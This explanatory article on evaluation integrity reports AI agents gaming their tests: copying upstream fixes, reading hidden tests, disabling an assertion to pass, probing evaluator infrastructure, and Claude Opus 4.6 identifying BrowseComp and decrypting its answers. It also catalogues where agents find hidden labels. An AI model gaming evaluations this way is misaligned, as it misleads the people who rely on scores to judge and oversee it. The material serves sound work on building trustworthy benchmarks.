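# Keeping Hidden Answers from AI Agents That Use Tools During Evaluation

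## How an agent evaluation works and where its answers are stored

An agent evaluation tests what an AI system can do with tools. In the older kind of test, a language model reads a question and writes an answer, and a program compares that answer with the correct one. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It calls a tool (such as a command line, a web search or a file editor), reads the result and acts again, until it finishes the job or runs out of time. Researchers use agent evaluations to compare models, engineers use them to choose coding assistants, and OpenAI uses them when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

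These evaluations all hide something from the agent, which may be a correct answer, a reference solution, a secret string or a set of tests. The general name for it is the hidden label. The agent can often reach the hidden label with its tools, and an agent that finds it will score well. The score then measures the agent's skill at finding things, which is usually different from the skill the evaluation is supposed to measure.

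### One task from start to finish

The `authenticate()` function in Django, a free Python toolkit for building websites, checks a username and password. Someone reported that it needlessly queried the database even when it had received no username. Django's developers fixed this years ago by adding two lines that stop the function if the username or password is missing. The bug is now a task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from twelve public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces both the bug report and the fix.

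According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an agent attempting this task receives the text of the bug report and the project's files as they stood before the fix. The benchmark withholds the tests and the developers' own fix, called the "gold patch" (a patch is a list of changed lines). Some of the tests fail because of the bug and must pass after the repair. Others already passed and must still pass, so that an agent cannot fix the login function by breaking something else.

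The harness, the software that runs the evaluation, starts a sandbox, an isolated computer environment containing the old Django files. It then starts the scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a description of the tools, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a command that searches the files for the word "authenticate". The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, which the model reads before making its next call. The model eventually edits a file, may run the tests it can see, and stops. If it takes too long, the harness ends the run; *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) allows 50 minutes per task. The harness brings in the hidden tests only after the run has ended. The grader, the code that compares the agent's result with the hidden label, runs these tests and records a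 pass or a fail. The harness also keeps the trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls and results.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same vocabulary and points out that a score reflects the model and the scaffold working together. How much the scaffold contributes seems to vary. Brand and Denain cite a model whose score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, but Dan and colleagues, who ran three newer models in three scaffolds each, found that the scaffold accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in which tasks succeeded. The scaffold also affects leaks, because it determines which tools exist and where they run. Some scaffolds run web searches outside the sandbox, so cutting the sandbox off from the internet does not block those searches. Dan and colleagues had to disable those tools separately.

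### Where the two lines are

This section uses four software terms. A commit is a saved snapshot of a project's files, with a note on what changed. The version history is the chain of commits, and copying a project usually copies its history too. A container image is a fixed copy of a file system, containing the operating system, the libraries and the project, from which a harness can start any number of identical sandboxes. A package registry is a public server from which installation programs download released versions of software.

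While an agent works on the Django bug, the answer exists in at least seven places:

- The project's website. Django's developers work in public on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can read the two lines and the discussion around them. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, examined 731 runs on a similar benchmark and found that this was the commonest source of copied fixes.

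- Later commits in the copied version history. Whoever builds the image copies the project and sets its files back to the day before the fix. That changes the files on display and deletes nothing. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public images of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks, contained the later commits in just this way, with the fix among them.

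- Newer releases in the package registry. Every Django release since the repair includes the two lines, and an agent with permission to install software can install one. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old trajectories at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, and found agents doing this on SWE-bench Verified. They also found agents reading newer code on GitHub.

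- Leftover build files. Building an image takes many steps, and a step can leave behind a downloaded archive, a compiled program or a second copy of the project. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a task from the Ansible project whose container still held a copy of the repaired code, hidden tests included. The agent read it and submitted the developers' own patch.

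- The hidden tests themselves. A test for the Django bug has to call `authenticate()` without a username and count the database queries, so anyone who reads it learns exactly what the repair must achieve. Sometimes a test gives away more than that. Jain describes an agent that got hold of hidden test files and wrote the expected error message straight into its solution.

- Public copies of the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a public dataset, and anyone may repost it. According to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, many benchmarks sit on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One agent in Jain's study came upon a mirror page with the hidden tests and the gold patch together.

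- The grader's memory. When the grader runs, the expected results have to be somewhere in the machine, and the agent's code runs there too, since nobody can test `authenticate()` without calling it. The agent has normally finished by this point. The code it wrote has not.

The last of these is easy to overlook, and its exposure depends on how the evaluator arranges the grading. SWE-Bench Pro's original harness ran the grader in the same sandbox that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues now apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the image and grade it there. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) goes further and runs the agent's code under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs. NIST reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw models access the answer that the evaluation used to check their work.

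A leftover file can also compromise an evaluation without containing the answer in readable form. One of Jain's cases concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a small program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq in the sandbox but could not, because whoever built the image had installed a version in which the bug was already fixed. The agent concluded that a fix must already exist and went looking for it.

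Because there are so many copies of the answers, removing one does little to show that agents can't reach the others. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a task whose maintainers had closed the route an agent had used to reach protected material. The agent's recorded steps failed when the maintainers replayed them, but in one of seven new attempts, an agent read the material from another copy. This evidence comes from only three repaired tasks, but the lesson hardly depends on the number, because a replay tests only the route an agent has already used. Jain's figures for how much such access adds to scores range from under one point to more than twenty, depending on the model and the benchmark.

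### Learned in training, or fetched during the run

An older way for an answer to reach a model is through its training data. Language models learn from enormous collections of public text and code, which include Django along with its bug reports and fixes. A model trained on the answer needs no tool to get it during the test. Researchers call this training contamination.

The Django bug is a documented case. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's number and a fragment of the bug report, with no access to files, and asked what the fix had been. The model produced the exact condition the developers had added. OpenAI also probed models from Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the gold patch or word-for-word details of the problem statement for at least some tasks.

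To find out how widespread this is, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without the project's files, while human experts watched for details that could not have come from the prompt. Every model they tested showed such recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That figure probably calls for some caution because it includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well might guess. Recall of actual patch lines or test details, which are much harder to guess, appeared in more than 18% of tasks.

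Chen and colleagues' second experiment is stronger evidence. They renamed files and functions, reordered the code and reworded the reports, without changing how the software behaved. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but held steady on tasks created after the models' release. The models had therefore been relying on familiarity with the older tasks, since changes that simply made tasks harder should have lowered success rates on the newer ones too.

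Fetching answers during the run and memorizing them in training are separate problems that need different fixes, although both can involve the same code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark built from changes that real projects have accepted, acknowledges that its reference solutions exist in public version histories and may also be in training data. Cutting off network access doesn't address the training data. Dan and colleagues say their own restrictions stop "retrieval at test time, not memorization during training".

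Evaluators usually counter memorisation by using tasks newer than the model. Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, describes a collection of 860 Python tasks that is expanded monthly. Each new task comes from a bug report and its fix that appeared after models' training data ended. This helps a good deal against memorisation, but not permanently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a model's developer may have had private access to material before its publication, and that later models can train on any tasks once they are published.

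New tasks do not prevent fetching. Suppose a model's training data end in January, a project repairs a bug in March, and an evaluator turns the repair into a task in April. The model cannot remember the fix, but an agent with a web connection can read it on the project's website, where it has been since March. Creating the task faster would not solve this, because the hidden tests and the reference solution both come from the developers' repair, so the evaluator cannot create the task until the repair exists.

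Keeping the code private does not stop agents from looking for the answer. Superconductor, a software company, describes agents that searched its code host for the merged solution during a benchmark run. The company responded by removing the later history from the agent's copy of the code and blocking direct web access.

The two kinds of leak also leave different traces. Fetching an answer requires a tool call, which the trajectory records. Recalling one from memory may leave no trace, though it occasionally shows in the model's written reasoning. In another Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was perhaps added around Django 4.1. An engineer who knew only the bug report would have been unlikely to choose that name.

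### What changes when the model has a shell

When a model only answers questions, an evaluator can check for leaks during the test by reading the prompt, which is the only information the model receives. The model has to remember or work out anything else. The evaluator may still worry that the answers were in the training data, but that leak would have happened before the test.

Leaks are harder to rule out when the agent has a shell, the command line through which people and programs operate a computer. With a shell, an agent can list directories, open files, run programs and, if the network is open, download things. The operating system allows or blocks each action based on the permissions of the agent's account, not the evaluator's intentions, so the agent can read any file that account can read, even if everyone forgot the file was there. To rule out a leak, the evaluator has to know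 everything on the image, every network address within reach, and what each tool can do on the agent's behalf.

Shao and colleagues describe how benchmarks progressed from fixed sets of questions to scripted simulations, sandboxes with tools, containers holding whole software projects, and finally live environments that change as the agent works. Designers had good reason for each change, since real work involves files, tools and other people's code, but each change also gave the agent access to more. Shao and colleagues argue that "every available action that can improve the score belongs to the effective task", even if the task description doesn't mention it.

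An agent can come across the answer without looking for it. Engineers read version histories to learn why code looks the way it does, and they install packages that software needs to run. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's containers exposed the fix to any agent that looked through the history during ordinary exploration. Removing the later commits lowered scores most for models whose exploration included the history.

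The benchmarks in these examples have since lost some credibility, only partly because of leaks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, for instance because their tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Dan and colleagues have since repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks and blocked all network access except to the model, but the public code fixes the tasks came from are still online.

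## When finding information counts as a leak

An agent that reads a project's version history may be doing its job or copying the answer, and it may run the same command in both cases. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell which findings count as leaks.

The problem is older than agents. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) dealt with programs that learn to predict a target from data, and defined leakage as information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The main difficulty is deciding what counts as legitimate. In an agent evaluation, the evaluator's intended claim about the agent's skill determines which sources are legitimate. A label leak occurs when information about the hidden label reaches the agent by a route that this claim excludes, even if the information is partial or the agent didn't look for it.

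Suppose two evaluations use the same Django bug. One measures whether an agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The other measures whether an agent can find an existing fix and apply it to an older version, which is routine work for people who maintain old software. In both, the agent opens the same GitHub page and copies the same two lines. This is a label leak in the first evaluation but intended behavior in the second, so nobody could identify the leak from the trajectory alone.

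### Two definitions of cheating

Evaluators write about cheating more often than leaks, and two government bodies define cheating differently. Writing for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman define it as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation", so that the measurement is no longer valid. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules", taken to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit.

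The difference is probably due in part to what AISI was testing. In its cybersecurity tasks, the agent has to break into a simulated computer system to find a flag, which is a secret string hidden there. Because the agent is supposed to break in, each task has a scope and a set of rules that define which systems it may attack.

The definitions often agree. An agent that ignores a rule against web searches and copies the flag from an online walkthrough has cheated under both. They differ on a case AISI describes, in which a set-up mistake had made a task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. AISI counts this as cheating, which seems right, but the model's score did not go up. CAISI's definition is about solving the task, so it fits such a case badly, though CAISI's researchers do use the phrase "unsuccessful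 cheating" elsewhere. But the definition easily covers an agent that copies a walkthrough when nobody has told it not to. Under AISI's, someone would have to argue that the walkthrough was out of scope even though no rule mentioned it.

METR (2026) joins the two ideas. Its definition covers both exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task disallows.

CAISI's definition is the more useful of the two for deciding whether to believe a score. But neither defines a leak, because both describe something the agent does, and an agent can receive leaked information without doing anything unusual.

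### Leaks and grader gaming

CAISI sorts the cheating it found into solution contamination and grader gaming. Solution contamination resembles a label leak, because the agent gets information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the task imitates. In grader gaming, the agent finds a submission that the grader accepts even though the work isn't done, without learning the answer. In CAISI's example from SWE-bench Verified, the bug was an assertion (a check built into the code) that failed when some keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion and passed.

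A better grader would help with disabled assertions, since the software is still faulty and more thorough tests might well catch that. It would do almost nothing about copied upstream fixes, which are correct repairs and will pass any fair test.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to work out which records in a telecom company's files belonged to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that compared the records. Another found the hidden labels in a public copy of the task and converted them into the required format. Both runs received the same reward, and comparing their outputs with the correct answer could not have told them apart.

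Sometimes a leak and grader gaming occur in the same run. The agent in Jain's study did both when it found the expected error message in hidden test files and passed the test by writing that message into its solution. Zheng and colleagues handle such runs by classifying each step. One condition in their scheme prohibits exposing protected information to the agent, and separate conditions cover tampering with the grader and the reward.

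### Noninterference applied to an evaluation

Computer security has an exact way to state that no information gets through. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. They modelled a computer as a machine that takes commands one at a time. Let w be any sequence of commands from all users, and let p(w) be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. The first group does not interfere with user u if, for every w,

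output to u after w = output to u after p(w).

In an evaluation the agent is the observer, and the hidden label is what must make no difference to it. Fix the task x. Write y for the label, a for the agent's sequence of actions, and O(x, y, a) for everything the agent observes while it carries them out. The evaluation satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence a and any two labels y and y′ that the evaluator might have stored,

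O(x, y, a) = O(x, y′, a).

This means that if the label were swapped for another and the agent took exactly the same actions, it would see the same results. If chance plays a part, the two sides are probability distributions. The actions have to match because an agent that opens different files will see different things whatever the label is.

CAISI found that a configuration file in one of its hacking challenges accidentally contained the flag. Changing the flag also changes that file, so the condition fails. It would fail even if no agent had opened the file, because the condition covers every sequence of actions an agent could take.

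So far this looks like the definition an evaluator would want. It runs into trouble with three quite ordinary evaluations.

Suppose a web-research question asks what year a bridge opened, and the agent answers correctly after finding a local newspaper's report. If the bridge had opened a year later, the newspaper would have printed a different year. The agent's observations therefore depend on the label, so noninterference fails. It would fail for every honest run on every question of this kind, because a test of searching needs answers that the agent can find.

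A list of permitted routes is still missing, and Goguen and Meseguer's framework can accommodate one. Under what they call channel control, two groups may communicate through a stated set of commands but must not interfere with each other in any other way. For the bridge question, the list includes the newspaper but not a page that reprints the test question with its answer.

Zheng and colleagues write such a list into a file that accompanies each task. In the customer-records task, the agent may see the records and use the network, but the public copy of the labels is forbidden, even though the agent can reach it over the network. The file also includes a question for the reviewer about whether the agent inferred its groups from the records or copied them. Evaluators who expose an answer on purpose can authorise this in a separate file that names the route.

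*VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge the exploitability of known vulnerabilities in software components, relies instead on unpublished labels written by its own security experts. Agents can therefore search the web for background, and the evaluator does not have to classify web pages as long as the labels stay secret. However, someone else may have published the same judgement about the same vulnerability.

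The definition also fails in mathematics, but for a different reason. Suppose the task is to factor 8,633. The question determines the answer, 89 × 97. Information theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty, and once the number is given, its factors are not uncertain in this sense. An answer sheet therefore carries zero bits of information about them, but it still saves work. Trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 divisions to find the first factor, while checking the sheet's answer takes one multiplication.

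Noninterference can catch some of this if y ranges over everything the evaluator might have typed into the answer file, including wrong answers. An agent that reads the file then sees a different answer when the file changes. But if the agent finds the factors on a website whose author worked them out independently, changing the evaluator's file doesn't change the website. Noninterference therefore holds even though the agent has skipped the task.

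Goguen and Meseguer knowingly set aside a similar problem, in which someone infers unauthorised information from authorised information. Such inference is a gap in security protection, but it is also the skill that a mathematics test examines, so the evaluator needs to know how much of it the agent did for itself. The definition must therefore account for computational effort. One way is to compare how often the agent succeeds with and without the suspect material, under the same limits on time and steps. Saved effort alone doesn't establish a leak, because a textbook also saves work and may be legitimate.

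The third case is a grader that replies during the run. An agent submits a solution, learns that it failed, and tries again. To be useful, the reply has to depend on the hidden label, so noninterference fails again. A login page has the same problem because it has to reveal whether a password guess was right. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers list password checking among the programs that seem secure even though they release some secret information. Deliberately releasing secret information is called declassification.

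Even if an evaluator deliberately releases only one bit per guess, an agent can extract more by guessing repeatedly. If a question has four options, three different wrong guesses reveal the answer. The main security concern in Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* is whether an attacker can get more out of the release mechanism than its designers intended. An evaluator who permits feedback should therefore specify what each reply contains and how many replies the agent gets. Running the grader only once, after the agent has stopped, avoids the problem because no reply reaches the agent during the run.

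With these additions, an observation leaks the label if it either depends on the label or saves the agent the work of finding the label, and if neither the list of permitted routes nor the declared feedback covers the observation.

### From an exposed answer to a misleading score

That definition covers what an agent could see. To decide whether a particular score is wrong, Shao and colleagues use a three-step test, which they write as Expose → Exploit → Mislead. The evaluation must have exposed something that can raise the score and that the agent was supposed to do without, the agent must have used it, and the resulting score must overstate the skill the evaluation is meant to measure.

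All three steps need evidence. The customer-records task exposed its labels to every agent with a network connection, including the one that did the work honestly, and throwing out that agent's score would be unfair. Zheng and colleagues therefore give separate verdicts when a task merely exposes a shortcut, when the record shows an agent attempting or using it, and when the evidence is missing or contradictory.

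The size of the distortion is the score gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score with the shortcut available, and S_intended is the score on the same tasks without it. For example, a benchmark might have 50 bug repairs, with the upstream fixes for 12 of them accessible to the agent. If the agent solves 36 of the 50 with access to those fixes and 27 without it, S_exploit is 0.72, S_intended is 0.54, and the gap is 0.18.

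If all nine lost successes were among the 12 exposed tasks, where the agent went from solving 11 to solving 2, the gap on those tasks is 9/12, or 0.75. Both figures are correct. The first measures the error in the headline score, and the second measures how much the answers helped on tasks where the agent could reach them.

The formula depends on a good estimate of its second term, S_intended. Shao and colleagues accept an estimate from a repeated run after repairing the leak, an experiment that removes the shortcut, or a defensible baseline. Without any of these, an auditor can still show that the agent used an answer but can't measure the effect. Removing the shortcut may also remove something useful. If the evaluator blocks the whole web and the agent loses the documentation along with the upstream fix, the estimate of S_intended will be too low and the gap too large.

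### Hard cases

A good first step in doubtful cases is to compare the evaluation with the real situation, as CAISI does, and consider whether someone doing this job would have had the information at the time.

Whether reading *version history* counts as a leak depends mostly on dates. An agent may read commits from before the bug report, since the developers had access to them too. The commit with the upstream fix is plainly excluded. CAISI found a case between these two, in which Anthropic's Opus 4 searched a project's history and found a later commit that changed tests related to the bug, but did not see the official fix. This still looks like a leak, since the tests indicate what the repair must do and the developer with the bug report had no access to them. Seeing the commit doesn't establish that it raised the score.

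*Official documentation* is usually harmless. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists consulting it as a legitimate use of the internet in hacking challenges. For tasks about a known vulnerability, CAISI now lets agents download and inspect the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but forbids looking up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. Documentation can still leak answers when it covers a newer version of the software than the task uses. For example, Django's current manual lists `edit_only`, the parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled from memory and that one task's hidden tests require. An agent that reads this manual instead of the one for the old version learns part of the answer.

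A *newer package release* is harder to judge, because installing packages is a normal part of the work, which is why CAISI had left the internet open on SWE-bench Verified. Installing another library that the project depends on is fine, but installing a repaired release of the project itself, as some agents did, gives the agent the upstream fix. The task puts the agent in the position of the developers before any repaired release existed, and the score is supposed to measure whether it can write the repair. Upgrading bypasses that test, even though it is often the sensible response to a bug in real life.

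Whether finding a published paper that contains the solution counts as a leak depends on what the score is supposed to measure, and the evaluator has to decide that before anyone can interpret the results. Shao and colleagues examined Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research problems, and found agents locating the source paper and copying its result. In a subset that they labelled by hand, runs whose content closely matched the paper averaged 0.850, while the others averaged 0.403. They describe this as a comparison on the same tasks. If the tasks had differed, the gap might only mean that papers are easier to find for easier problems. The paper is a leak if the score is supposed to measure independent derivation. But if the score is supposed to measure how well an agent does research with access to the literature, finding the paper is part of the skill, because a scientist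 who didn't look for it would be doing poor work.

The remaining case is *a file that the agent read but did not use*. Shao and colleagues do not count such a run as misleading if nothing from the file influenced the submission. This is a reasonable rule for audits, since an auditor needs evidence, but the file may have influenced the agent in ways an auditor cannot see. An agent can solve the problem, open the answer file, see that the answers agree and stop. Its submission contains nothing copied, but without the file it might have kept working and spoiled a correct solution. By the definition above, there was a leak whether or not the file affected the submission. The score may stand, preferably with a note, and repeating the run without the file would settle the doubt.

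### Whether an agent that broke no rule has cheated

CAISI's earlier instructions for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, did not forbid agents from looking up flags or walkthroughs online. Some agents did so, which raises the question of whether they cheated.

The agents arguably did not cheat. The evaluator gave them a goal and a tool that could reach it, and mentioned no restriction. "Cheating" normally implies breaking a rule that the cheat knew or ought to have known. Stated rules are also an unreliable guide to what evaluators want. CAISI's old instructions for the vulnerability tasks forbade looking up "any additional information", so an agent that downloaded the source code would have broken them, although CAISI itself thought that reasonable. AISI reports that models often described their cheating as allowed, and grants that some may have misunderstood.

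On the other side, a hacking challenge is clearly a test of hacking, even without a written rule saying so. A human competitor who copied a flag from someone's blog would not be excused because the instructions hadn't mentioned blogs. AISI also observed models that considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, so misunderstanding is a poor excuse in those runs. This side of the argument seems stronger where such reasoning exists, but often there is none to read, and then the evidence doesn't show how the model interpreted the task.

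The validity of the score does not depend on who is right. Suppose two agents copy the same flag from the same walkthrough, but only one breaks a rule by doing so. That difference matters to anyone thinking of giving them real work, but both scores are equally worthless as measurements of hacking skill. NIST's *Background* takes this position for CAISI's evaluations, where validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

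Conversely, an agent may edit a file outside the permitted area without affecting its result. Shao and colleagues record this as a breach of the rules and let the score stand. They also found a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission, so the score was wrong even though the agent had used no trick.

Clear rules are still worth writing. NIST points out that loopholes penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely, so a ranking may partly reflect which models used shortcuts. A stated rule reduces this problem if the evaluator also enforces it.

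Enforcement, however, does not recover the measurement. METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a software task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. The model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. Marking them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. When an agent copies an answer, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have found one itself, so scoring the run as either a failure or a success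 relies on an assumption. To find out, the evaluator has to rerun the task with the answer out of reach.

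## Answers found through web search

A reasonable web search query can return the hidden label. Researchers call it search-time contamination when a search returns the test question with its answer, or other material about the test. Finding the answer in an ordinary source, such as the newspaper in the bridge example, doesn't count as contamination.

### From the question to the copied label

People who write hard benchmark questions usually combine several unusual details so that only one answer fits. That combination may appear on the web only in copies of the benchmark. When an agent searches for those details, a copy of the benchmark can match the query better than any page about the actual subject. If the copy lists the answers next to the questions, the agent can read the answer there.

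*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run on a question about which years an African author worked as a probation officer. Well over a hundred steps in, the agent wrote that the question was likely from a benchmark and searched for its exact wording. The results included a dataset record with the question and an answer, and the agent's final answer matched the one in the record. However, the agent had already found the same years in independent sources, so the leak may not have affected its answer.

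An agent can also come across the answer without suspecting a test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tongyi Deep Research, Alibaba's search agent, opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the correct answer to a medical question it had been asked. The agent dropped its line of reasoning and gave the answer from the page. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI data company Scale AI, describes an agent that had worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset, and submitted that one instead.

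The copy in that last case came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Its developers keep the dataset behind an access gate on Hugging Face, but some people with access have uploaded it again without a gate. Some also removed the canary string, a marker text that helps AI companies recognise a benchmark and leave it out of their training data.

### Scale AI's measurements

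Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity search agents on HLE, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, which they ran four times). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. By this measure, about 3.4% of HLE questions were contaminated for each agent. The rates were about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, so the study's summary figure of "approximately 3%" best describes HLE.

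The test is crude. Its pattern for HLE is just the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", and it misses every copy on a site whose address doesn't match. A matching address also doesn't prove that the page contained the answer.

The agents did better on the contaminated HLE questions than on the rest, by more than 10 percentage points for one agent and 20 for another, but the contaminated questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore reran those questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence because both runs used the same questions. On GPQA, the rerun showed an effect for one agent that had not appeared when contaminated questions were compared with the rest.

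The effect on the headline score is small, and simple arithmetic shows why:

change in overall score = share of questions leaked × change in accuracy on those questions

With 3.4% of questions leaked, even a 15-point drop on those questions lowers the HLE score by only half a point. That difference matters when two models are nearly tied, but it would not close the 2.2% gap on HLE that Han and colleagues mention between two OpenAI models.

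Blocking one site says nothing about copies elsewhere, so they also changed what the agents could search on the full benchmarks:

- With no search at all, the strongest agent's HLE score fell to about a third and its SimpleQA score to less than half. GPQA scores hardly moved, which suggests that the models could answer most of those questions unaided.
- With only Hugging Face blocked, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell modestly.
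- With only Hugging Face allowed, the agents did much worse than agents that could search older pages from the whole web.
- With search limited to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell below the unrestricted ones but stayed well above those without search.

The last result is the hardest to interpret. Pages from after the release evidently helped, but they include ordinary new articles as well as copies and discussions of the benchmark. Perplexity's date filter relies on the pages' stated dates, so it may also have let newer pages through. The experiment therefore gives a rough upper bound on contamination from the newer pages, and the true amount could be well below it.

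In these mid-2025 tests, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspected that those companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews, which would mean that this temporary protection was accidental.

### Three grades of contamination

Wang and colleagues object that a web address doesn't show what the agent read. They distinguish three levels of contamination, each with its own detector.

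*Benchmark metadata leakage* means that the search results include pages associated with the benchmark, whether or not the agent opens them. The detector checks the pages' URLs for dataset hosts, exam-preparation sites and benchmark names. *Question-context leakage* means that the agent retrieves the question's wording, or the article it was based on, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question. *Explicit answer leakage* means that the retrieved material contains both the question and its answer. A language model judges whether this has happened. Compared with human labels on one benchmark, it found 83.3% of the real cases and raised no false alarms.

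Tongyi Deep Research then took six medical benchmarks. It found explicit answers for about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent and difficult set, and for 24% in MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams that many websites reproduce. On MedQA, which comes from the US licensing exam, the agent's provisional answer was right 8% of the time before it found an explicit answer and 90% afterwards. The first figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted "no answer yet" as wrong. The two weaker grades did not reliably help. Agents that had seen only benchmark-related web addresses tended to reach the right answer more slowly, probably because they search longest on the questions they find hardest.

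The study's headline finding is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, but this figure is less reliable than the rest. It appears to come from subtracting the agent's score on the 77 questions for which no search result looked benchmark-related (20.8%) from its score on the full set of 149 HLE questions (24.8%). The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149. Even if it would have missed all three without help, copying added only two percentage points, and the remaining difference may only mean that the 77 questions were harder.

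The same subtraction on MedMCQA implausibly suggests that leaks hurt the agent, which scored higher on questions with no suspicious search results (90.2%) than on the whole set (87.3%). A rough alternative is to assume that, without leaks, the agent would have scored 72.5% on the exposed questions, as it did on the full set with web search turned off. On that assumption, the leaked answers added about five points. This is also a guess, since legitimate searching would have helped with some of those questions, but it shows that 4% is not an upper limit.

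A high leakage rate does not always inflate a score by much. Gemini Deep Research, Google's search agent, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks are unlikely to have added more than about two points. Another commercial agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, the index of medical papers. Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, though finding the relevant abstract is arguably part of what a medical search agent is meant to do.

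### BrowseComp and the recovered answers

Evaluators can turn off web access when testing medical reasoning, but not when using BrowseComp, which tests the ability to search the web. The benchmark has 1,266 questions about facts that are online but hard to find.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives BrowseComp results for a single agent and for a team in which a lead agent delegates the research to others. An improved check later found that the single agent had solved three problems (0.24% of the questions) in unintended ways and the team eleven (0.87%). Teams may be more exposed because they search more widely, but the counts are so small that chance could explain some of the difference.

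Anthropic marked the single agent's three answers as wrong. It reran the team's eleven problems with the leaks blocked, and the team solved eight. Both scores fell by 0.24 points, the single agent's to 83.73% and the team's to 86.57%. Marking all eleven wrong would have understated what the team could do without the leaks.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model worked out which test it was taking in two of the team's runs. One run used about 30 million tokens (fragments of words) on searching. After hundreds of failed searches, the model suspected that someone had written the question for a test because it was so specific. It considered the benchmarks it knew of, identified BrowseComp, and recovered the protected answers. In one run it checked the answer with an ordinary search before submitting it, and in the other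 it submitted the answer directly.

The model tried the same approach on 16 other tasks and failed. In four cases it searched for the benchmark instead of doing the research and never gave a usable answer, so looking for a leak can also lower a score. The Decoder reports that Anthropic does not consider the behaviour a security problem, because nobody had restricted the model's searches, but the company is concerned about how far a model might go to finish a task.

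BrowseComp's developers had encrypted the answers, but the key was also public because anyone who runs a public benchmark needs readable answers for the grader. Encryption of this kind still helps against programs that only copy or match text. A search engine that indexes the scrambled text won't match it to a question about the subject, and a company that collects web pages for training gets nothing readable. But an agent that can run code can decrypt the file as the grader does, with little extra effort. Encryption protects the answers from such an agent only if the evaluator keeps the key private and does the grading. Han and colleagues had warned in August 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple gates and encryption.

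### Traces of earlier runs

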